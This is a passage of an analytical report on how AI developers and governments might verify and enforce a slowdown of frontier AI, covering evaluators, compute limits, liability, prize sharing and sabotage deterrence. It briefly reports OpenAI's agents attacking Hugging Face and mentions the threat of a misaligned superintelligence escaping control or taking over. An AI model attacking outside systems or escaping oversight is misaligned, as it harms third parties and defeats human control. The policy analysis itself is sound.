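In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work on their premises, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* describes his four levels of international agreement, from easiest to hardest. This report adds the last column of the table.

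| Agreement | What it limits | What the parties would need to observe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on narrow, dangerous uses | For example, using AI to make biological weapons | How models respond to dangerous requests |
| Testing before release | Release of untested models | Test results, and whether the company released the model it tested |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | How fast AI models may build better AI models | What a company's internal models are working on |
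| Full pacing or a pause | The overall rate of development | All large training runs and much of the research |

Outsiders can partly check a ban on dangerous uses by testing released models. A speed limit is harder to check because it restricts work inside companies. Amodei compares it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles, but satellites can count missiles. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, points out that a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where a model is answering questions about recipes. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground tests, which countries couldn't detect from a distance.

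A limit on the speed of AI development also has to be defined in measurable terms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve their future models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates how much such waits would delay two milestones.

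| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, and they assume that companies apply the wait throughout the period of rapid progress. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate, even if there are six more generations of models before the most dangerous ones. Six waits would add up to 12 weeks, and the real delay would probably be shorter because researchers can keep using the previous model.

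Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block capable models until their safeguards are good enough. Experts can't yet settle whether a given safeguard is good enough, but they can measure computing power.

Finally, the parties need a way to respond to cheating. If their only option is to start racing again, a single false alarm could end the agreement. Amodei's proposed law would allow a more limited penalty, in which a government blocks a model's release or its use inside the company. No court can impose such penalties on a powerful state, so some strategists consider sabotage.

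### Counting chips and data centres

Training an advanced model takes many specialized chips, and few companies can make them. Inspectors could register chips at the factory, track their sales, and check that they are where their owners claim. They could also look for undeclared data centres, which are hard to hide because they are large and use a lot of electricity.

This method detects hardware, often before anyone has used it, because a large data centre takes many months to build. It is slower to detect chips that smugglers have diverted to a hidden site. This delay matters more when more chips are missing. Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second (this report's figures).

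| Hidden chips | Time to complete a forbidden run |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 29 days |

Inspectors who count every three months could therefore tolerate losing track of 1,000 chips, but not 100,000. If better methods cut the required computing power by 90%, 10,000 chips could also finish in 29 days. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who thinks that such efficiency gains account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. As methods improve, any fixed limit on computing power would need frequent revision.

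Outsiders also learn little from chip counts about how a company uses the chips it has declared. To check that a company is observing a waiting period or a cap on research, somebody has to see what happens inside it.

### Evaluators inside companies

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. They would have badges, desks and company laptops, as bank supervisors sometimes do. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as arguing that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices.

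METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and reported on 5 November. According to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. Outsiders could hardly have measured this themselves. They learned of it almost three months after the visit began, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

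An evaluator may notice a breach within days, but rivals can respond only once they hear about it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden progress, the delay before rivals find out determines whether pacing can last. An agreement could therefore require evaluators to report certain breaches immediately, without asking the company's permission. The evaluators could tell rivals whether a company was complying without revealing how its models work.

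Evaluators can still miss a project that a company keeps from them, and critics in the Los Angeles Times question how independent evaluators could be. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution says that such auditing will remain "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies settle their commitments and make them public. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day waiting period, but techtrenches.dev notes that he doesn't name anyone to check that companies wait the 14 days.

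### Reports on internal models

Companies could also report on models they have not released. Amodei's law would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally. It would also require companies to publicly disclose serious incidents. Reports can reach a regulator on the day a training run begins, but a dishonest company can leave things out.

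Penalties for lying make a claimed slowdown more credible. When Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model, nobody outside the company had seen the original schedule. But Anthropic had sold shares to the public earlier that month, and its prospectus of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even techtrenches.dev accepts that the company moved something in its schedule.

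Reports are more useful if companies measure progress in the same way. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published internal figures on the perplexity of the company's models, a measure of how well they predict text. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives some of these figures. On a logarithmic scale where lower is better, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and models below 0.8 showed major new abilities in mathematics and hacking. Pachocki expects more surprises between 0.70 and 0.68. He wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits until they can monitor AI better.

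The measure is hard to compare across companies because it gives the average error per token, and they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, with a total error of 1.04 per word. A model that uses 1.3 tokens per word would score 0.80, while one that uses 1.6 would score 0.65. A common limit of 0.68 would stop the second developer and leave the first free to continue. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, warns of this problem because Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Measuring error per character would remove this distortion.

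Perplexity also covers only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training, so a limit on perplexity would have missed it. The proposal doesn't specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

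### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal things that chip counts and official reports miss, such as a secret project or a plan to mislead evaluators. But nobody can predict when they will speak, and those who do may know only some of the facts or have a grievance.

Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it in any month, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it within a month is 87% if 200 people know and 18% if only 20 do. Legal protection and rewards could raise these chances, while strict secrecy and fear of retaliation would lower them.

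Automation may weaken this check, because a company whose AI agents do most of the research can run a secret project with fewer people. By Anthropic's own count, its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

### Promises and replies in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits the simple race models, because a company that promises to stop regardless of what its rivals do lets them overtake it and gets nothing in return.

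Anthropic later offered to slow down if all its rivals did the same. A critic writing on techtrenches.dev dismissed this as a promise the company would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. A single holdout can likewise block an assurance contract that requires every party to sign.

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development, since every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

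The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* shows that the signatories agreed on little beyond that. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. The letter did not commit anyone to slowing down. Its main effect may have been to create something close to common knowledge, since employees of rival companies could all see how many of the others shared their concern.

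Sam Altman and Elon Musk replied quickly to Amodei's September essay. Altman agreed that the industry should pace development and said OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

Governments were less receptive. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

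On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures could make later promises easier to verify, but they don't limit the pace of development, and the accord is voluntary.

A few days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China. Neither limits AI development. But news of an incident could persuade both governments that the risk is higher than they thought, and in the one-shot models, a higher perceived risk can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

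### Why some companies paused alone

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026 without an agreement. OpenAI paused first, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Altman called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August, OpenAI said it had paused one kind of training for two weeks. In September, after further incidents, it announced a broader pause for its most capable models.

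Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer. It then delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident prompted this delay.

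A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would not do this. But in the simple models disaster harms every developer equally, whereas in practice some harms fall mainly on the developer that causes them. In the earlier illustration, with a prize of 1 and a 5% risk of disaster, a developer's expected payoff from going fast is 0.25 higher than from being careful if its rival is careful, and 0.475 higher if its rival is fast. Any extra harm to the developer that goes fast reduces both figures.

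| Expected private cost of going fast | Game |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.3 | Stag hunt |
| 0.5 | Careful is always best |

Private costs explain OpenAI's pauses fairly well. Its agents had attacked another company, and another attack could have brought lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. Private costs may also explain part of Anthropic's delay. Thieves who copied its next model would take the product that Anthropic had spent the most to build, so better security would partly pay for itself even if no rival improved its own.

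A company's reputation can also affect whom it hires and keeps. Amodei says that many recruits choose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies then become more interested in the practice, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". The same pressure can hurt Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that two Anthropic researchers, Jacob Coxon and Joe Benton, left and publicly criticized the race to develop AI shortly before the September essay.

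Investors' reaction is harder to interpret. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress and reduce revenue, yet its shares rose about 7% on the morning the November essay came out. Funds that track certain stock indexes had to buy the shares that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay. There is even less evidence about liability, because both companies have mainly cited safety and security as the reasons for their pauses.

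The pauses may also have involved little sacrifice. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Smaller research projects continue during the delay, and Anthropic released two new models in early November. However, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

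Other disadvantages of a delay are easier to see. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). These moves could slow the company for longer than the delay itself.

A company may also go first in the hope that others will follow. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* concludes that a leader with a small lead can gain by slowing down if it sees even a modest chance that its rival will then slow down too. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators suggests that this can work for measures that require little sacrifice, but it has not yet worked for those that require more. Hours after Amodei announced the delay and the waiting period, OpenAI called for limits on how much smarter than people an AI may become, but it gave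 no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement.

These pauses are therefore evidence against models in which all the harm is shared. They show little about whether a company would give up a decisive lead, because no company has had to yet.

### Cartels and competition law

An agreement among the leading companies to slow down closely resembles a cartel. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies in one country would set the rules for everyone, protected by an antitrust waiver. Cohere competes with those companies, so he also has a commercial interest, but that doesn't invalidate his objection. Large companies can also afford testing, evaluators and waiting periods more easily than newcomers can.

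Anthropic's lobbying has given critics more reason for suspicion. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill the company had been promoting in Congress. According to techtrenches.dev, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden some state safety rules, but Anthropic soon said it would revise that part.

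Amodei took a different position in his November essay, writing that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as adding that compliance should not protect companies from liability. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so small developers would be exempt until they became serious rivals.

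Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output or hold back products. Amodei concedes that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Altman replied that OpenAI did not have to wait for an exemption before working on safety. That is true of measures a company takes alone, such as inviting evaluators, but a joint limit on training is legally riskier. Governments could avoid much of this problem by setting the limit themselves after public debate, instead of letting companies negotiate it in private.

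Like a price-fixing cartel, a pact to slow AI would harm outsiders in some ways, since they would wait longer for new medicines and other benefits. But outsiders would also face a lower risk of disaster, a benefit that the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model ignore. A pact is easier to defend if it limits dangerous research while leaving companies free to compete on price and on existing products.

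### The risk of falling behind a rival state

A slowdown in the United States could help China catch up. Amodei responds that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. He also wants to preserve the American lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and preventing the theft of models. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him saying that this lead provides the "breathing room" for pacing.

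The New Indian Express argues that asking the United States to slow down is in tension with asking it to widen its lead. It cites a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which two players may both pause, both race, or both prefer to pause but fear betrayal. In a fourth case, called Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. Subversion ends when the laggard comes to see catastrophe as worse than it did before, but restricting the laggard's access to chips does not end it. Restrictions could still give the leader more time, but they may also make the laggard less willing to negotiate.

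How much the United States can slow down alone depends on its lead. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A waiting period that delays the automation of AI research by two months would fit within that lead if China didn't speed up in response, but a slowdown of several years would not.

Lifland believes it will take many years to make the risk very small, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume development as slowly as he could without losing to China. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he believes developers can make AI safe with less delay.

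Both positions depend on knowing what China is doing. A government may abandon a pause needlessly if it overestimates its rival's progress, or lose its lead without noticing if it underestimates that progress. The Toda Peace Institute, in *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, recommends drawing on decades of arms control experience to design verification for periods of low trust. It also recommends that a body with wider membership than any one coalition have the power to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems, partly because countries that share the danger may not accept rules they did not help write.

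## Liability, shared gains and threats

Developers who agree to slow down must hold back even when they might gain from racing. Governments and rivals can also change the incentive to race. They can charge developers for the danger they create, share the winner's gains with the loser, alter the number of competitors, or threaten to wreck the project of anyone who races.

### Liability

Liability works like the fine in the ten-player game, because it makes a developer pay for harm that would otherwise fall on the group. In Tan's model, a shared catastrophe doesn't discourage a player from leading, since it costs that player the same whoever deploys. A penalty that only the deployer pays doesn't cancel out in this way. Suppose the leader must pay an extra *P* if its AI turns out to be unsafe. The leader's payoff falls by (1 − *π*)*P* while the follower's stays the same, so the preemption threshold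 rises to

(*C* + (1 − *π*)*P*)/*π*.

With a cost of 1, a safety probability of 0.5 and a disaster cost of 10 for each player, the threshold is 2 + *P*, where *P* is the penalty. A penalty of 20 therefore raises the threshold to 22, the point at which deployment begins to benefit the two players combined. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls this the double liability rule, because the penalty is twice what a disaster costs one player.

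A penalty of 10 is enough if each player trusts the other to wait. The leader already suffers its own loss, so the penalty only has to make it count the follower's. Deploying is then worth 0.5*V* − 0.5(10 + 10) − 1, which is above 0 only if the prize exceeds 22. But a player who expects its rival to deploy will face the shared loss either way, so the penalty has to replace that loss too, which doubles it to 20.

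Tan says that the larger penalty eliminates the suicide region. This is true if the region ends at the joint threshold of 22, but the penalty also raises the leader's own break-even point from 12 to 32. Between 22 and 32, a player who expects its rival to deploy will still go first at an expected loss, though part of that loss is now a payment to someone else.

Collecting the penalty is harder than calculating it. After a global catastrophe, there may be no court to order payment and nobody to receive it. Even after a smaller disaster, a company can't pay more than it owns. A company with assets of 6 that faces a penalty of 20 will act as if the penalty were 6, which raises the threshold only to 8.

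Tan proposes making developers put up the money before they deploy, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. A developer that deploys without an independent safety certificate loses the money, whether or not anything goes wrong. The formula doesn't quite match this design, because the penalty in the formula applies only when the AI is unsafe. If the developer is certain to lose its deposit, a deposit of 10 is enough, since that equals the average loss from a 50% chance of losing 20.

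A certificate removes the penalty, so the scheme depends on how well the certifier judges safety. If the certifier approves a system that has a 50% chance of being safe, the threshold drops back to 2.

Tan accepts that no company or state could put up a deposit large enough to cover global ruin. He thinks liability suits severe but survivable disasters, such as the failure of critical infrastructure, and points out that even a small deposit delays deployment somewhat. But a player who expects permanent dominance may be willing to lose the deposit, and no authority stands above states to hold their money.

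Compulsory insurance could help when a developer's assets wouldn't cover the damage it causes. Suppose a careless developer has a 2% chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, a careful one has a 1% chance, and each has $10 billion in assets (figures added here). Without insurance, a developer can lose only $10 billion, so being careful saves it an average of $100 million a year. If an insurer covers all the damage and charges a premium equal to the expected loss, being careful saves the developer $1 billion a year.

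An insurer has to be able to tell careful developers from careless ones and stay solvent after a disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition already pushes AI companies to prevent many kinds of accident, partly because safety is hard to separate from product quality. It finds that they neglect research on possible catastrophes more, and cites reports that leading companies have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. Insurance could therefore help most with catastrophic risks, but insurers will also find those risks the hardest to price and cover.

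### Sharing the prize

Liability leaves the winner's prize intact. Sharing the prize reduces the fear of coming second. If the follower receives a share *S* of the gains from a safe AI, a player prefers leading to following when the prize is above

*C*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*),

and leading is profitable in itself when the prize is above

(*C* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*π*).

With the same numbers as before, the thresholds are as follows.

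| Follower's share | Leading beats following above | Leading is profitable above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 12 |
| 25% | 4 | 16 |
| 40% | 10 | 20 |
| 5/11 (about 45%) | 22 | 22 |
| 48% | 50 | 23 |

At a share of 5/11, the two thresholds meet at 22. A safe AI then gives the leader 12 and the follower 10. The AI has a 50% chance of being safe, so their expected gains are 6 and 5. The leader's 6 just covers its expected loss of 5 from a disaster plus its cost of 1, and the follower's 5 just covers its own expected loss.

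Tan's formula for the required share is

(1 − *π*)*D*/(*C* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*),

which also gives 5/11. He derives it by making the preemption threshold equal to the joint threshold. The two methods agree because, at that point, the players' payoffs are equal and add up to 0, so each must be 0.

Giving the follower a small share can make matters slightly worse. At 25%, the range in which players would deploy at a loss is 12 wide, compared with 10 when the follower gets nothing. With a share above 5/11, players may instead hold back when deployment would be profitable. At 48%, for example, a prize of 30 would make deployment profitable for both players, but each would rather let the other do it. Tan prefers to err toward delay, because the harm from delay is limited, while the harm from ruin may be unlimited.

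He suggests sharing the prize through a "windfall clause", which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. The players would agree in advance to redistribute any gains from AI. To slow the race, the money has to reach the rival. If the winner gave 5/11 of the prize to people outside the race, the preemption threshold would rise only from 2 to about 3.7. A company's promise to share its profits with humanity therefore gives a competing company little reason to slow down. It could do more to reassure a rival state whose citizens would be among the recipients.

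The winner would also have to pay after winning, when it might be too powerful for anyone to force it to. A faced the same commitment problem in the five-period example. A windfall clause is therefore more believable from a company that will remain subject to a national court than from a state that expects to dominate the world.

### Trading technology for restraint

A leader can make its promise more believable by sharing something before it wins. Stafford and Trager, in a preliminary draft published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explain why sharing technology can work when sharing money can't. If the leader makes regular payments to keep the laggard out of the race, it will stop paying once the laggard has fallen too far behind to compete. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal. If the leader pays everything at the start, the laggard can take the money and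 race anyway.

Sharing discoveries keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race if the leader breaks its promise, which gives the leader a continuing reason to share. The laggard gains access to discoveries that it would lose by racing. The two also avoid duplicating each other's research, and the laggard receives technology that the leader has already tested.

When being ahead is very valuable, the leader and the laggard will agree that the laggard should stop competing only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is far behind can't threaten to catch up, so the leader has no need to make a deal. One that is nearly level presumably has too good a chance of winning to give up. But if ordinary advances in AI bring only small benefits, a leader may be able to persuade even a distant laggard not to compete.

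Stafford and Trager find that such deals can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly. Their example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries receive help with civilian nuclear energy in return for not seeking nuclear weapons. About 40 countries could build these weapons, but only nine have done so. Stafford and Trager think civilian assistance helped persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to accept these terms, though they also credit alliances with nuclear powers for the treaty's wider success. Critics think the assistance helped spread weapons technology.

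That criticism could be more serious for AI. A government can provide a power reactor and inspect how the recipient uses its fuel. But a method that makes one AI model more efficient may do the same for many others, including the kind the laggard agreed not to build.

### Comparing liability with a shared prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) builds a model that helps compare these two remedies. Three labs each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Devoting more brings advanced AI sooner and improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but it also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the value of all three. When weighing that risk, each lab counts only its own loss.

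Gan then removes the incentives to race one at a time. In one case, each lab counts all the danger that its own research adds, as it would under perfectly enforced liability. In another, speed has no effect on who wins the prize, which resembles complete prize sharing. The table gives the chance of catastrophe under two assumptions about how dangerous the race is.

| | More dangerous race | Less dangerous race |
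| --- | --- | --- |
| Labs race | 75% | 25% |
| Each lab counts all the danger it adds | 33% | 8% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins | 12% | 10% |
| All labs follow the best common speed | 6% | 4% |

(The 8% and 10% follow from proportions that Gan reports.) Removing the contest for the prize helps much more than liability in the dangerous case and slightly less in the other. This difference depends partly on how Gan sets up the model. He assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, then makes the contest strong enough to produce that result. The more dangerous the race, the stronger the contest has to be to explain why labs still race.

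The 75% is an assumption in the model, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The table is therefore more useful for comparing remedies than for predicting the risk.

A partial remedy also helps. If the prize made up a quarter of the labs' total value instead of half, the risk in the more dangerous case would fall from 75% to 49%. Measures that improve safety without changing the incentives reduce the risk less than they could. If every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the labs would also speed up their other research, and the risk would fall only to 54%. With a common limit on speed as well, it would fall to 4%. Gan concludes that the audits in the White House Accord may reduce the risk without slowing the race.

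Labs could also end the contest by publishing every discovery immediately, so that none could get ahead. In the model, they would then slow to the best common speed and take 69 months instead of 18 to reach the most advanced AI. In practice, labs publish late and keep some work private. Publication also helps foreign rivals, an effect the model leaves out.

### Changing the number and size of competitors

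In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more competition shifts resources from safety to speed, so mergers can make a race safer. Risk also rises with the number of labs in Gan's model, from 53% for two labs to 75% for three and 81% for four. But a merger of American companies doesn't remove the rivalry with China, and it gives the remaining companies more power over customers and governments.

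Limits on resources such as computing power have less predictable effects, because extra resources can raise or lower the risk depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size described earlier. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), extra resources can make a market with few firms safer, because each firm can put more into both safety and speed. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded market but increase it in a concentrated one. Dziuda suggests that policymakers limit the number of competitors and support those that remain. To use this advice, a regulator would need to know whether the industry is above or below the critical size, which nobody has measured.

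Commitment devices would let a firm convince its rivals that it will stay cautious. Gan is less optimistic than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about how much the rivals would then slow down. If one of three labs cuts its research almost to zero, the others reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction a common rule would bring. If the prize is small compared with the labs' other value, modest restraint by one lab can even make its rivals speed up.

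A government could also enter the race with a project that puts safety before speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that such a project can offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. But the project would have to stay cautious while others were ahead, which may be difficult for a government that fears losing to a foreign rival.

The model may also explain why racing companies sometimes ask for regulation. A rule that applies to all of them relieves each of the pressure to keep up, so a firm can support it purely out of self-interest.

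### Deterrence by sabotage

None of the remedies so far can easily control a powerful state that refuses to cooperate. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states deter each other by threatening to sabotage any rival's aggressive bid to dominate through AI before it can succeed. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from a cyberattack on a training run to a missile strike on a data centre.

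This addresses the lack of enforcement. In Tan's model, the follower can't punish the leader after deployment, but sabotage lets it respond beforehand. Suppose the prize is 22. A player who deploys while the other waits can expect a gain of 5, but loses its cost of 1 if the rival wrecks the project first. If sabotage succeeds with probability *z*, racing is worth

5(1 − *z*) − *z*.

The threat deters the player only if this is below 0, which requires *z* to be above 5/6, or about 83%. A larger gain requires a more reliable threat. If the expected gain were 50, *z* would have to be above 98%.

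The rival must also be willing to carry out the threat. If it lets the other player deploy, its expected loss is 5, so even if sabotage were certain to work, the rival would attack only if it expected to lose less than 5 from retaliation.

Root reaches a more pessimistic conclusion in his RAND model of the United States and China. The two countries' economies would grow most if they cooperated, but in a single round each country does better by sabotaging the other, so both do. In MAIM, by contrast, the threat of sabotage is supposed to make carrying it out unnecessary. Deterrence works only if a state that holds back is safe from attack, which is not the case in Root's single-round game.

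Root then adds repeated play, the option of a preemptive strike, and "wonder weapons" made possible by AGI. Each makes the rivalry less stable. Repeated play can support cooperation, but by the folk theorem it can also support much worse outcomes. Root is more hopeful when he adds risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control. These could create the conditions for an agreement to prevent the spread of dangerous AI.

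### Can states know when to strike?

A commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a LessWrong post about artificial superintelligence, asks how confident anyone could be that they would notice if a deal were broken. A state with only a 50% chance of discovering a project in time would fall well short of the 83% in the example.

States also have to decide what counts as a bid for dominance. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants considered what might happen if China reached AGI before any American company. They disagreed about how much of an advantage this would bring, and their views affected which responses they would consider. They wanted the US government to be able to assess quickly whether the advantage would last. If American officials can't agree on when a rival's progress becomes intolerable, the rival will struggle to know what to avoid.

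Waiting for clearer evidence may not solve this. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out the argument that a small lead could grow rapidly once AI automates its own research. A state might therefore have to act while its rival's project still looked like ordinary commercial development. If the threshold for acting is set late, there may be no time left to act, but setting it early could make almost any leading AI company a target.

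The most serious objection to MAIM is the risk of escalation. The target might respond to sabotage with attacks of its own, and both states may have nuclear weapons. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after a visible attack, whereas under MAIM it must attack first, based on an estimate. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* offers an alternative to what it calls threats of preventive war.

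Supporters can reply that states could start with limited cyberattacks, and that doing nothing is dangerous too. In the argument IAPS sets out, a misaligned superintelligence might take over, which would threaten every state, whoever built it. This gives a state a reason to stop even a rival that has no hostile plans.

The reply is weaker if AGI wouldn't be decisive. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon argues that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. If he is right, a state can survive coming second, so it has less reason to risk war by attacking. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make the rivalry more stable by shortening the period when ambiguity about each side's progress invites miscalculation. It would also leave less time for safety research.

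### Preparing to come second

A state can also reduce the harm it would suffer from losing the race, without its rival's agreement. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is meant to help the country avoid disaster however the race develops, not to win the race or slow it down. Mueller had earlier co-written an assessment of the sabotage proposal, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025).

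The RAND model of two countries shows why this might also reduce the pressure to race. In the earlier example, the first country to build AGI gets 10, the other gets 2, and a country that accelerates alone gains 2 by outpacing its rival. If the shared risk lowers each country's payoff by 1.5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If better defences then raise the payoff from coming second to 6, outpacing the rival gains a country only 0.25 × (10 − 6) = 1. This is less than the 1.5 it loses from the shared risk, so the game becomes a stag hunt.

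The Rideout strategy avoids two of the main difficulties with sabotage, because a state can strengthen its defences without having to catch a rival in the act or decide when to attack. Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances between the two sides, which could help them trust each other once the game is a stag hunt.

Resilience can also weaken the case for restraint. If the same defences reduced the shared harm from 1.5 to 0.8, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again, though both countries would fare better in a race than before. And if the main danger is a superintelligence that escapes human control, preparing for a rival's weapons may offer little protection.

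## Selection among competitors and among copies

Liability, prize sharing and deterrence are meant to change what players choose. But a group can leave its Pareto frontier even if no member changes its behaviour, because the members who show restraint become a smaller share of the group. If companies that skip safety tests outgrow careful ones, they will eventually make up most of the industry.

### How selection works

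Selection requires that members of a population differ, that later members resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. These conditions can hold without genes or intentions. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) takes them from the biologist Richard Lewontin and applies them to web browsers, where users abandoned Internet Explorer and Microsoft built its successor on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

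The replicator equation describes what follows. If variant *i* has a share *x*ᵢ of the population and grows at rate *f*ᵢ, and the average growth rate is *F*, then

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *F*).

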